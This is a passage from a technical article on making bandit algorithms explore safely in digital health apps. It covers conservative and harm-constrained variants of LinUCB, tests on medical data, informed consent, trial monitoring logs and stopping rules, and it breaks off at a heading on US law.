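If a user in the pain programme has a flare and does not report it, the filter leaves the workout on the list, and LinUCB ranks the options as it would on an ordinary day. At first, the breathing exercise ranks highest. After 18 more breathing exercises on ordinary days, each with a reward of 0.5, the score for breathing drops below the workout's 0.647, and the next person gets the workout. If that person has an unreported flare and the workout gets a reward of 0, the algorithm lowers its estimate for workouts on ordinary days.

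The simplest remedy is to ask about flares before each suggestion, although frequent questions are a burden. Some users in the study by Hofer and colleagues said they told the app things they would not tell their friends. That is encouraging, but the team interviewed only nine people, and someone with an eating disorder may hide it from an app as well.

When there is no answer, the programme can treat the day as a flare and fall back on a low-risk option. If answers were missing as often as in PowerED, this would rule out workouts about a quarter of the time. The right default also depends on the danger. A breathing exercise is sensible when the danger is too much exertion. The back pain protocol defaulted to full therapy sessions, which suited its setting better than a recorded message would have, because the danger there was too little care.

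Strict rules can block useful care. Rabbi and colleagues note that some clinicians advise people with chronic pain to rest, while others tell them to stay active without overdoing it. A rule against all movement during a flare would impose the first view on everyone, but a rule against interval workouts would still allow a gentle walk.

Screening people out also means that a trial provides no evidence about them. The trial of an online mental health service described in *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws participants who report suicidal thoughts at any of six follow-ups over 24 weeks. It will therefore have little data on what happens to participants after they develop suicidal thoughts, and the average outcome for those who remain may look better than it should.

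Jaroszewski and colleagues describe a less restrictive approach in a trial of smartphone therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. The trial, which did not use a bandit, excluded people who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month but accepted those with an earlier history. Of the 80 participants, 8 had ever attempted suicide.

Participants answered questions in the app each week about thoughts of death and suicide. An answer above a set level alerted a clinician, who phoned the participant within 24 hours. Everyone had passed the initial screening, but ten participants later reported having such thoughts several times in a single week, so screening alone would not have been enough. The app also showed anyone with suicidal thoughts a message advising them to seek help, with links to emergency services. Jaroszewski and colleagues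 now advise against telling everyone with such thoughts to go to an emergency room, because this is unnecessary for many people and could harm some.

No participant reported a suicide attempt, but with 80 people this is compatible with a risk of up to 3.7%, and 27.5% of the answers about suicidal thoughts were missing. The phone calls were manageable because the app raised only 12 alerts over the three to six months that each person was followed. At the same rate, a programme with 1,000 similar users would have to answer about 150 alerts in that time.

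## Can the algorithm be made to explore safely?

A hand-written rule works only against a danger that someone has foreseen and that the app can detect, so researchers have also tried to make the algorithm more cautious. Some require its total reward to stay close to that of standard care. Others make it estimate harm separately from reward and drop any option that might be too harmful. A simpler approach is to explore less.

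### Staying close to standard care

A conservative bandit may explore only while its total reward stays close to what a baseline policy, such as standard care, would have earned. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, turned LinUCB into such an algorithm, called conservative linear UCB or CLUCB. At every decision $t$, it must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(a_i)\;\ge\;(1-\tau)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(b_i)$$

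where $\mu_i(a)$ is the expected reward of option $a$ at decision $i$, $a_i$ is the option the algorithm picked, and $b_i$ is the one the baseline would have picked. The number $\tau$, which the paper writes as $\alpha$, is the share of the baseline's reward that the algorithm may lose. With $\tau=0.1$, its total must never fall below 90% of the baseline's.

CLUCB assumes that the designers already know the baseline's expected reward, for instance from years of records. Each decision has five steps:

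1. From the results of its own earlier choices, the algorithm builds a confidence set for the reward weights.
2. It finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound. This is the candidate.
3. It works out a worst-case total. This is the known reward from all the decisions it left to the baseline, plus the lowest total that any weights in the confidence set give for its own past choices and the candidate together.
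4. If the worst-case total is at least $1-\tau$ times what the baseline would have earned by now, it picks the candidate. Otherwise it picks the baseline's option.
5. If it picked the candidate, it uses the result to update the confidence set. If not, it leaves the set as it was.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per decision, $\tau$ is 0.1, and an untested option could earn as little as 0. Trying that option at the first decision could leave the total at 0, below the required 0.45, so the algorithm follows the baseline. After nine decisions it has earned 4.5, which is 90% of the 5 that the baseline would earn in ten, so it can first try the untested option at the tenth decision. If the option earns 0 and its worst case stays at 0, the algorithm can next try it at the twentieth.

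The guarantee covers only the total reward across users, so good results for nine users can offset harm to a tenth. An option that always earns 0 could go to one user in ten indefinitely without breaking the condition. Even if the condition applied to each user separately, someone who gets 420 suggestions over twelve weeks could still get 42 that earn nothing.

In the hypothetical pain programme, CLUCB delays the bad workouts but does not prevent them. Suppose the baseline is always the breathing exercise, every decision is made during a flare, and the bonus with $\alpha=1$ is used in place of the full confidence set. The workout's lower bound is −0.595, so the algorithm first suggests it in the 22nd flare. If that workout earns 0, the algorithm suggests the next one in the 41st. Plain LinUCB would have suggested both in the first two flares.

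The condition also doesn't prevent rare injuries from an intervention with a good average reward. The workout that injures one person in 500 has an average reward of 0.5988, which is above the baseline, so each time it is suggested, the condition becomes easier to meet.

### What the caution costs

Kazerouni and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, CLUCB meets its condition at every decision and its regret is at most the usual LinUCB bound plus a constant. The constant is the largest gap between the best option and the baseline, multiplied by the number of decisions that CLUCB leaves to the baseline. According to the last step of their proof, that number is at most

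$$1+\frac{114\,d^2(\sqrt\lambda S+R)^2}{\tau r_l(\tau r_l+\Delta_l)}\left[\ln\frac{64\,d(\sqrt\lambda S+R)D}{\sqrt{\lambda\delta}\,(\tau r_l+\Delta_l)}\right]^2$$

Here $r_l$ is the baseline's lowest expected reward, $\Delta_l$ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best option, and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. The other symbols mean the same as in the confidence sets for LinUCB. The length of the run, $T$, does not appear, so the loss from caution becomes proportionally smaller the longer the programme runs.

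With four weights, $S=1$, $R=1/2$, $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$, a baseline reward of 0.5 and $\tau=0.1$, this constant allows about 190 million baseline decisions if the baseline might already be the best option. The true number should be far smaller, but the proven limit is too large to be useful for a twelve-week programme.

Simulations are more encouraging. Kazerouni and colleagues generated 100 options with four features each, used the tenth-best option as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 decisions each. CLUCB never violated its condition, while plain linear UCB violated it often in the first 1,000 decisions, especially when $\tau$ was small. CLUCB chose cautiously at first, but its average regret per decision then moved towards that of plain linear UCB.

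The cautious start may be longer than necessary. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a hypothetical conservative algorithm that was given its true total reward, and found almost the same regret as for plain UCB. Most of the delay therefore came from loose worst-case estimates, not from the safety condition itself. Their own algorithm estimates the reward from past choices by taking the rewards it actually received and subtracting a margin for chance. If the top-ranked option fails the safety check, the algorithm looks for another promising option that passes before it falls back on the baseline. A pain programme that included a gentle stretch could then learn about the stretch while the workout still failed the check.

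Garcelon and colleagues also describe a version that checks the total only at set times, such as every few days, which leaves more room to explore between checks. A manager who reviews a website's sales every week might well accept that, but a better total at the next check doesn't help a patient who has already received a harmful suggestion.

Sometimes an app has only the probability of a flare. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to this situation by replacing the unknown features with their averages, and tests it on synthetic data and maize records. If the chance of a flare is 20%, the flare feature in the pain programme becomes 0.2. The workout scores 0.725 and breathing 0.677, so the workout becomes the candidate. One in five of the people who get it will be in a flare. The conservative check can delay that suggestion, but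 again it depends only on the total.

### A floor for every decision

A stricter condition applies to each decision separately. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires every option the algorithm picks to have an expected reward above a fixed threshold, with high probability. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) likewise sets a minimum reward for each round. Good results for other users then cannot offset a poor suggestion. With a minimum of 0.45, the pain programme could not suggest a workout during a flare, however well the breathing exercise had worked.

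Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, set a minimum reward for each user in each round, equal to a chosen share of what the baseline would earn for that user. Their algorithm can still fall below this minimum, but they proved that the expected number of violations grows roughly with the number of weights and hardly at all with the length of the run. They assume that the context affects only how much an option's results vary, not its average result. This assumption fails for a workout that helps on ordinary days and hurts in a flare. They tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

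A safety floor based on standard care compares a person's result under a new treatment with the result they would have had under standard care, which nobody observes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates this missing outcome. The method trains a prediction model on one part of the past records of standard care and uses the other part to measure the model's errors. It then adds a margin to the prediction, wide enough to cover, say, 99% of outcomes. The algorithm counts a new treatment as a violation if its result falls too far below this upper estimate, and becomes more cautious when violations are too frequent.

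The method keeps the share of violations at or below a rate the designers choose. At a rate of 1%, up to 100 people in 10,000 could do worse than the limit allows. If the new patients differ from those in the records, for example because they are older, the designers can give more weight to the records that resemble them. Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of chemical reactions and on film ratings, not on patients.

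### Limits on estimated harm

A floor on reward offers no protection when a harmful option earns a good reward. Another family of algorithms therefore records harm as a second number. In a simple version for LinUCB, the algorithm fits separate weights $\hat\gamma_a$ for the harm of each option and permits an option only if

$$x^\top\hat\gamma_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}\;\le\;h$$

where $h$ is the highest expected harm the designers will accept. Among the permitted options, it picks the one with the highest reward score. Uncertainty thus counts in favour of an option when the algorithm estimates benefit and against it when the algorithm estimates harm.

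Suppose the pain programme scores harm from 0 to 1, has recorded no harm so far, and uses $\alpha=1$ and $h=0.2$. The estimates of harm are then all 0, so each upper bound equals its uncertainty bonus. The last column shows how many more harm-free trials in the same context each option needs before it passes.

| Context | Option | Upper bound on harm | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Breathing | 0.214 | 4 |
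| Ordinary day | Workout | 0.218 | 4 |
| Pain flare | Breathing | 0.410 | 20 |
| Pain flare | Workout | 1.024 | 25 |

No option passes in either context, so the algorithm cannot suggest anything or gather the trials it needs. Even the breathing exercise, which nobody suspects of doing harm, needs 20 more trials during flares. Trials on ordinary days would barely lower its bound for flares.

The algorithm needs an option that the designers already know to be safe. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) assume that one option's expected harm is known to be below the limit. If the designers don't know how far below, the algorithm first uses that option repeatedly to find out. Sending nothing might be the safe option in an exercise programme, but it would be a poor choice in a programme like PowerED, where the danger is too little care.

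Even if clinicians declare the breathing exercise safe, the limit still blocks the workout during flares, because only workouts during flares can lower the workout's bound. In this case the limit has the same effect as a hand-written rule.

An algorithm can gradually widen the range of permitted options if they differ by degree. Khezeli and Bitar combine safe options with exploratory ones, so that each step goes only slightly beyond what has already been shown to be safe. Suppose the pain programme can set the workout's intensity anywhere between 0 and 1, and harm rises in proportion to intensity. At an intensity of 0.195, the bound falls from 1.024 to 0.2, so the algorithm may suggest a very light session in a flare. After each harm-free session it may suggest a slightly harder one, and after 84 of them it may suggest the full workout. But if the danger begins only above a certain intensity,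 the light sessions make dangerous ones look safe.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) also assumes that the options form a continuous range that includes zero. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins by choosing at random from a small set of options that would be safe under any plausible weights. It then works out which options are safe for every set of weights that still fits the data, and picks the most promising of these. The algorithm doesn't observe harm directly, so its designers have to know a formula that links harm to the same weights that determine the reward. Few health programmes would have such a formula, so a separate record of harm is more practical.

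In this model, the bound on regret depends on where the best option lies. If it is clearly inside the safety limit, and the designers know by how much, the bound grows with $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms. If it is exactly on the limit, the bound grows with $T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 decisions these terms are 100 and 464, ignoring constants. The second case matters for drugs whose benefit keeps rising with the dose until side effects become unacceptable, because the best dose is then at the limit. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* describes a change to its algorithm that gives a bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in this setting.

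### How strict a limit can be

A limit of 0.2 is loose, because it permits a risk of one in five if harm is a yes-or-no event such as an injury. With a limit of 0.01, the breathing exercise would need 9,995 more harm-free trials in flares, and with a limit of 0.002 it would need about 250,000. Under the rule of three, about 300 people would be enough for the first limit and 1,500 for the second. Its bound shrinks as one over the number of trials, whereas the LinUCB bonus shrinks as one over the square root of that number. A direct count among similar people is therefore much more informative about rare injuries than a LinUCB bound.

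These numbers also depend on $\alpha=1$, which does not give a valid 95% bound. With the multiplier that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derived, and the same $S$, $R$ and $\delta$ as before, the breathing exercise would need 205 harm-free trials instead of 20 to meet the limit of 0.2.

Pacchiano and colleagues apply a weaker limit. Their algorithm assigns a probability to each option, and only the average harm, weighted by those probabilities, has to stay below the limit. If clinicians have certified the breathing exercise as harmless, the algorithm may send the workout to as many as 19.5% of people in a flare, because 0.195 times the workout's harm bound of 1.024 is about 0.2, the limit. Each of these people gets a full workout, with a harm bound about five times the limit.

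The regret bound is proportional to $d\sqrt T/(h-h_0)$, apart from logarithms, where $h$ is the limit on expected harm and $h_0$ is the expected harm of the safe option. The closer $h_0$ is to the limit, the less room the algorithm has to explore. The cautious estimates of harm may also exclude the best policy, and to compensate, the proof multiplies the reward bonus by $(2+h-h_0)/(h-h_0)$. With a limit of 0.2 and a harmless safe option, that factor is 11, so the algorithm explores very strongly among the policies that remain.

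*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) covers limits that hold with high probability and limits that hold only on average, and extends the method to several limits at once. A health programme would usually need the stricter, high-probability type, because each patient receives one particular option, not an average of several.

### Expected harm and actual harm

Even a limit on the expected harm of each option allows some people to suffer much more harm than the average. Suppose a treatment has an expected harm of 0.15, and the harm to individuals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The treatment meets a limit of 0.2 on expected harm, but about 31% of the people who get it will suffer harm above 0.2.

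Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the harm that actually occurs. Their algorithm chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and both the average harm and its variability grow with the dose. A dose $a$ is safe if

$$g(a)\left(x^\top\gamma+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta}\right)\le h$$

where $g(a)$ is the strength of the response as a share of its maximum, $x^\top\gamma$ is the patient's expected harm at the full dose, and $\kappa$ measures how much harm varies. The probability that the actual harm exceeds $h$ is then at most $\delta$. Since the algorithm does not know $\gamma$, it uses the worst value in its confidence set, which adds a second, separate chance of error.

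If the treatment in the example above is a full dose and $\delta$ is 0.05, the condition requires a dose with about half the full response. This lowers the proportion of people who suffer more than 0.2 from 31% to about 0.7%, but the patient also loses about half the benefit. The proportion is well below the permitted 5% because the formula has to work for many other distributions too.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's simulations, with limits from 0.1 to 1, the actual harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of decisions, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limited only the expected harm. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the other algorithm was not meant to limit actual harm. They also used records of ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the harm, but left tests in clinical settings for later.

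The designers don't have to name a safe option, because the model assumes that a dose of zero does no harm. That assumption suits a new drug better than a treatment that patients already depend on. However, the designers must know the curve $g$ in advance.

A small risk per decision can add up for one person. If each decision had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, someone who received 420 suggestions would have a 98.5% chance of exceeding it at least once.

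### Exploring less

The simplest way to reduce exploration is to lower $\alpha$. The table shows the effect in the pain programme if every workout in a flare earns 0, every breathing exercise earns 0.5, and the data from ordinary days stay the same.

| α | Workouts suggested in flares | Flares in which they occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1st, 2nd, 18th, 87th, 985th |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1st, 52nd |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1st |
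| 0.1 | 1 | 4th |
| 0.05 | 0 | None |

A lower $\alpha$ removes most of the repeated workouts, but only a very low $\alpha$ removes the first one. At 0.05, the algorithm would also never discover a workout that helped in flares, and the designers can't tell from the data in advance whether such a workout exists.

Setting $\alpha$ to zero makes the algorithm greedy. Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy algorithm can still learn well if users are varied enough. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0>0$ and every vector $u$,

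$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top\,\mathbf 1\{x^\top u\ge0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0$$

With two options, the greedy rule divides the possible contexts into two halves, according to which option looks better. The vector $u$ is the difference between the two sets of estimated weights. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the contexts in one half, and $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much they vary in the direction in which they vary least. The condition means that, however wrong the estimates are, each option goes to a varied group of people, whose results then correct the estimates.

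Under this condition, the greedy rule's regret with two options grows only with $\ln T$. The proof also assumes that the two options are nearly equal for only a small share of users, and that new users arrive independently from an unchanging population. With more than two options, Bastani and colleagues proved only that the greedy rule succeeds with some probability.

Most health models break the diversity condition because they include a constant feature. In the pain programme, the context is $(1,z)$. If $u=(-1,0)$, then $x^\top u$ is −1 for everyone, so the half where $x^\top u$ is positive is empty and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. One option can then look worse for every user, so the greedy rule stops choosing it and collects no more data on it that could correct the estimate. Leaving out the constant would force the model to predict a reward of 0 for anyone whose features are all 0,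 which is seldom realistic.

In simulations by Bastani and colleagues with two options, three features and 10,000 decisions, the greedy rule had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling when the contexts were diverse. After they added a constant feature, the greedy rule's average regret grew in proportion to the number of decisions, because it got stuck in some of the 1,000 runs.

The Greedy-First algorithm starts greedy and keeps checking whether each option is still getting varied enough data. If one isn't, the algorithm switches to a method that explores. In simulations, it never switched when contexts were diverse, and when they included a constant feature it switched in only 69 or 139 of 1,000 runs, depending on the set-up.

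In the pain programme, Greedy-First would eventually detect that there is no data on the workout during flares. If it then switched to exploring automatically, someone in a flare would get a workout. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could instead decide at that point whether to explore the option or drop it. Clinicians would then have a specific question to answer before any exploration, such as whether anyone should try an interval workout in a flare.

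### Tests on medical data

Researchers have tested many of these ideas on medical problems, but mostly on old records or simulated patients. Warfarin dosing is a popular test problem because a public dataset includes the dose that suited each patient. Researchers can therefore check any dose an algorithm picks against the recorded one without treating anyone.

Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithms on the warfarin records and three other healthcare datasets, averaging the results over 100 random orderings of the patients. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one. The greedy rule and Greedy-First did best on brain recordings and eye movements. On fetal heart-rate recordings, the greedy rule got stuck and Greedy-First did best.

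The greedy rule also had the lowest regret on the warfarin data, but it never gave anyone the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so ignoring them lost less reward than learning to identify them would have. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) reports that the dataset covers 5,528 patients and that the smallest of three dose groups in an earlier analysis contained 13% of them. If that was the high-dose group, the greedy rule would have given about 700 people too low a dose. Bastani and colleagues point out that the rule would do poorly if mistakes with these patients counted for more.

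The 2021 paper avoided such a small group by dividing the doses into four groups of nearly equal size. Its simplest comparison was a "doctor" who always prescribed the most common dose level, which was right for 27.9% of patients. This is a low standard, since real doctors adjust the dose as they see how a patient responds.

*Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits* (Xiao, 2019) compared several bandits with a fixed dose and with a more demanding baseline, an existing formula based on clinical information. All the bandits did better than the fixed dose, but only some matched the formula. A programme that already has such a formula might gain little from an algorithm that has to make mistakes on patients to learn.

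An algorithm can also learn from past records without exploring at all. In *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit*, Huang, Downs and Rahmani (2024) derived dosing policies entirely from records of earlier decisions. These policies used no genetic data but did better than the comparison methods, even when the earlier decisions had been poor. This approach avoids exposing new patients to exploration, but an algorithm cannot learn from records alone what happens when patients get a treatment that nobody like them has had.

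Two other projects included explicit limits on harm. *ESCADA* (2021) describes an algorithm that chooses mealtime insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, to bring blood glucose close to a target without letting it become dangerously high or low. On simulated patients, the algorithm did better than rule-based dose calculators and simple adaptations of a UCB algorithm. It can also show a clinician the estimated probability of low or high blood glucose for a given patient, meal and dose, which is much more useful for judging safety than a single score.

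*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) presents SEEDA, an algorithm for dose-finding trials of new drugs. It is designed to help as many patients as possible while keeping toxic effects below a limit. It outperformed existing adaptive trial designs in experiments on synthetic and real-world datasets. Dose-finding suits these methods fairly well because doses have a natural order and trial staff look for toxic effects. In an exercise app, the suggestions usually have no natural order and there are usually no staff looking for harm.

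### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees hold only if the model is right. If nobody was harmed in the programme that has tried the workout 1,000 times at each of pain levels 1, 2 and 3, a straight-line model predicts no harm at pain level 9, with an upper bound of 0.16. That is below the limit of 0.2, so the algorithm permits the workout at a pain level for which it has no data. The valid multiplier raises the bound to 0.52, which blocks the workout. But after 10,000 harm-free workouts at each of the three levels, the bound falls to 0.18 and the algorithm permits it.

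Averaging is a problem here too. If the workout harms only the one user in 20 who has an undisclosed eating disorder, its average harm is 0.05, well within the limit.

A limit on harm also works only if the harm is recorded. Suppose a workout injures 30% of users, and two of every three injured people never report back while everyone else does. The recorded injury rate is then only 12.5%, so once the uncertainty is small enough, the algorithm will treat the workout as within the 20% limit. A programme that measures only steps has no injury data to which it could apply a limit.

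CLUCB needs an accurate estimate of the baseline's reward, though it does not need a record of harm. Suppose old records put the reward from standard care at 0.5, but care has since improved and now earns 0.6. With $\tau=0.1$, an algorithm that always picks options worth 0.45 appears to lose the permitted 10% but actually loses 25%. A second version from Kazerouni and colleagues learns the baseline's reward and uses the highest plausible value in its check. This protects against a poor initial estimate, but the proof still assumes that the reward weights stay the same.

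## Who checks a system that keeps learning?

Before launch, an ethics committee can review a bandit's list of options and its rule for choosing among them, but not the choices themselves, because those depend on results that don't exist yet. Someone therefore has to keep checking after launch. In a trial, the researchers, the committee and sometimes an independent safety board do this. For a commercial app, a regulator may do it, or the company may be the only one checking.

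### What should participants be told?

US rules for federally funded research require a consent form to describe foreseeable risks, identify experimental procedures and disclose alternatives. A form that says only that an app "personalises" its suggestions leaves out exploration altogether. In a UCB programme, participants would need to know:

- that the software sometimes suggests an option with a lower predicted benefit in order to learn about it
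- which options are the most demanding and which offer the least support
- what the reward measures, including any deduction for staff time
- whether their results affect what other people get
- how to refuse a suggestion or leave

The designers could also let people decline exploration but stay in the programme, by setting $\alpha$ to zero for them. In the hypothetical pain programme, someone who declined would get the breathing exercise in a flare, because it has the higher estimate. The drawback, as with screening people out, is that the programme would learn less about them.

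Researchers usually justify assigning treatments at random by appealing to clinical equipoise, Benjamin Freedman's 1987 term for genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. An uncertainty bonus instead measures how little data the programme has. The workout's bonus in a flare would be just as large if every physiotherapist advised against it. The algorithm can also remain uncertain after experts no longer are. LinUCB suggests a fourth workout on the 87th flare, after the first three have all earned 0. A large bonus therefore justifies exploration only among options that clinicians consider reasonable for that person at that moment. The back pain trial came closer to this standard, since nobody knew which patients could manage with shorter calls.

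### Is exploration an experiment on people?

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues describe systems of this kind as "autonomous experimentation". They acknowledge that large experiments on users are not new in computer science, but they are concerned that software now runs the experiments itself, including in areas such as health care and transport, and that the particular risks of this have had too little attention. They also warn that some common remedies do not work well for these systems.

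Exploration is a form of experiment, because the programme gives someone an option partly to learn from what happens to them. It makes no difference to that person whether a researcher or a formula chose the option. Automation adds two problems. Nobody looks at each assignment before it takes effect, and the experiment has no natural end, since a rule like UCB1 returns to poor options for as long as it runs.

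Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues more broadly that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without institutional checks to prevent harm. Part of the gap comes from the US rules, which define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company whose bandit explores only to improve its own app may therefore need no ethics approval for work that a university would have to submit for review.

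The main reply is that fixed rules also expose people to untested choices. PEARL's fixed rule did no better than random messages, although it came from an established theory of behaviour change. Lee and colleagues think the survey behind it could not capture changes in people's circumstances. Without a randomised comparison, the rule could have stayed in use for years.

This is a good argument for testing fixed rules too, but people still need to consent to exploration. A designer who writes a fixed rule presumably believes it suits the people who get it, whereas LinUCB can suggest an option even when it predicts another would help more. PEARL's participants gave informed consent. An ethics board approved the protocol, and later changes needed its approval unless they were necessary to remove an immediate hazard. However, the team registered the trial retrospectively, which makes it harder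 for outsiders to confirm what the researchers had planned.

### What the Oralytics team recorded

The Oralytics team has published detailed accounts of how it monitored its toothbrushing trial. Some of the same researchers also ran MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. In spring 2024, 122 people used the app for 30 days each. Like Oralytics, MiWaves used a version of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt.

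For each decision, Oralytics saved the context, the choice, its probability and the reward, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). It also saved the raw sensor data behind the reward, the random seeds and a record of every code change. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) adds that in both trials the researchers recalculated the model after each update and checked it against the logs. For LinUCB, the equivalent record would include $A_a$, $b_a$, $\alpha$, the permitted options, and each option's estimate and bonus.

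The log must also preserve the data the algorithm used for each decision. In one deployment of HeartSteps, step counts sometimes arrived late and the algorithm used estimated counts instead. The system didn't log these estimates, and the true counts later overwrote them, so nobody could reconstruct some of the decisions. If a flare report in the pain programme arrived late, the app would treat the day as ordinary and suggest breathing. The report would then overwrite the record, changing the day to a flare. An auditor who recalculated the scores would find the workout ahead, at 1.452 to 0.906, and wrongly conclude that the software had malfunctioned.

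### Which failures did the monitoring catch?

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven incidents in which the Oralytics algorithm or its data supply failed.

| Failure | Incidents | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's service went down | 2, over two days each | 23 and 24 | Latest schedule stored on the phone |
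| Algorithm could not read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | New schedule, with a 50% chance of each prompt |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 2, over six days and two days | 1 each time | Data saved but left out of the next update |

The stored schedules helped the most people. Every morning, the system drew up prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone could keep delivering prompts without the algorithm. Staff found another problem themselves when the dashboard showed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The central software had not waited long enough for the algorithm's reply and had sent some people blank schedules. Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

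In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the software didn't pass this on to the algorithm, so some people received choices meant for someone else. The developers fixed the fault within a day. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* classes this as a yellow issue, less urgent than a red one, which is reasonable when the choice is between a prompt and no prompt. But in a programme like PowerED, giving one patient another patient's session could be a serious clinical error.

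The random fallback is also safe only if every option is harmless. If the pain programme used it, half of the people in a flare would get a workout whenever the algorithm failed. The breathing exercise would be a safer fallback.

### Faulty software and bad learning

The researchers deliberately limited their definition of a learning failure to technical faults such as malformed data. The definition excludes poor starting values and changes in the population. A bandit that works as designed but learns from a misleading reward would therefore not trigger an alert.

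Bad learning is also hard to recognise while a programme is running. In Oralytics, the estimated benefit of a morning prompt rose over the trial for people who had brushed poorly, had received several prompts and had not opened the app. Trella and colleagues later reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, and similar trends appeared by chance. Staff watching only the live estimates could have mistaken the trend for learning. For evening prompts to poor brushers who had received few prompts and had not opened the app, the trend in the trial was stronger than chance could easily explain.

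A monitor for bad learning would need to track outcomes that are not part of the reward, such as injuries, and compare how often reports are missing after each option. It could also check whether suggestions for the same context keep switching, which Guo and Xu found can happen with LinUCB when its model is wrong.

### Who could stop the algorithm?

Oralytics staff checked the dashboard every day. If someone was getting too many or too few prompts, they contacted the software engineers, who also received automatic emails about faults. The engineers investigated, repaired the fault and restarted the service if necessary. This workflow makes the engineers responsible for repairs, but it doesn't name a clinician or safety board with the authority to stop the algorithm if it causes harm.

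Researchers also have a scientific reason not to intervene. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running algorithms without manual changes during a trial, because such changes make it unclear what participants received. But they describe how the MiWaves developers corrected an error in the time of day mid-trial and gave the new code its own version number. A protocol can avoid much of this conflict by stating in advance who may stop the algorithm, for what reasons, and what participants will get instead.

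If engineers try to stop LinUCB by freezing its records but leave the bonus in place, the untried workout keeps its score of 1.452, and everyone in a flare gets it. To prevent this, they must also set $\alpha$ to zero, remove the workout from the list or switch to a safe fallback.

### Stopping rules

The published limits are triggers for an alert, not for stopping. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Oralytics checked for anyone who had been assigned a prompt at every decision point in the past seven days, or at none. MiWaves raised an alert if a person had been assigned prompts at more than 80% or less than 20% of decision points in a week. It applied the same limits to the share of active participants assigned a prompt at a single decision point. It also raised an alert if the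 probability of a prompt was below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Designers need to work out how often people would cross such limits by chance. With 14 decisions a week and a 50% chance of a prompt each time, a person would cross one of MiWaves' weekly limits in 1.3% of weeks, or about six alerts for 122 people over four weeks. The team reports that it never detected this type of issue, so it may have counted only alerts that turned out to be real faults.

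A stopping rule for harm can be a simple count. Suppose the pain programme withdraws an option once $k$ of the first 50 people to receive it have reported an injury. If each person independently has an injury risk of $p$, the probability that the rule withdraws the option is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{50}{j}p^j(1-p)^{50-j}$$

| True risk of injury | Stop at 1 injury | Stop at 2 | Stop at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
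| 1% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% | 46% |
| 10% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

If a 1% risk is acceptable and a 5% risk is not, stopping at two injuries is a reasonable compromise, though it would miss a 5% risk about a quarter of the time. Staff can check the count after every report without raising the false-alarm rate, because the count never goes down.

The full set of rules for the programme might be:

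- After one hospital admission or other serious event that could be related to an option, staff suspend that option in that context for everyone until a clinician has reviewed the case.
- After two injuries among the first 50 people, they withdraw the option.
- If the share of missing reports after an option is ten percentage points higher than after the breathing exercise, they suspend it and phone the people who have not replied.
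- If the logs don't reproduce the algorithm's choices, everyone gets the breathing exercise until engineers have found the fault.

The duty clinician and the duty engineer should each be able to stop the algorithm without the other's approval, but only a clinician should be able to restart it after a possible injury. The thresholds here are illustrative, and a real programme would have to base them on how serious and how common the harm is.

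### The law in the United States

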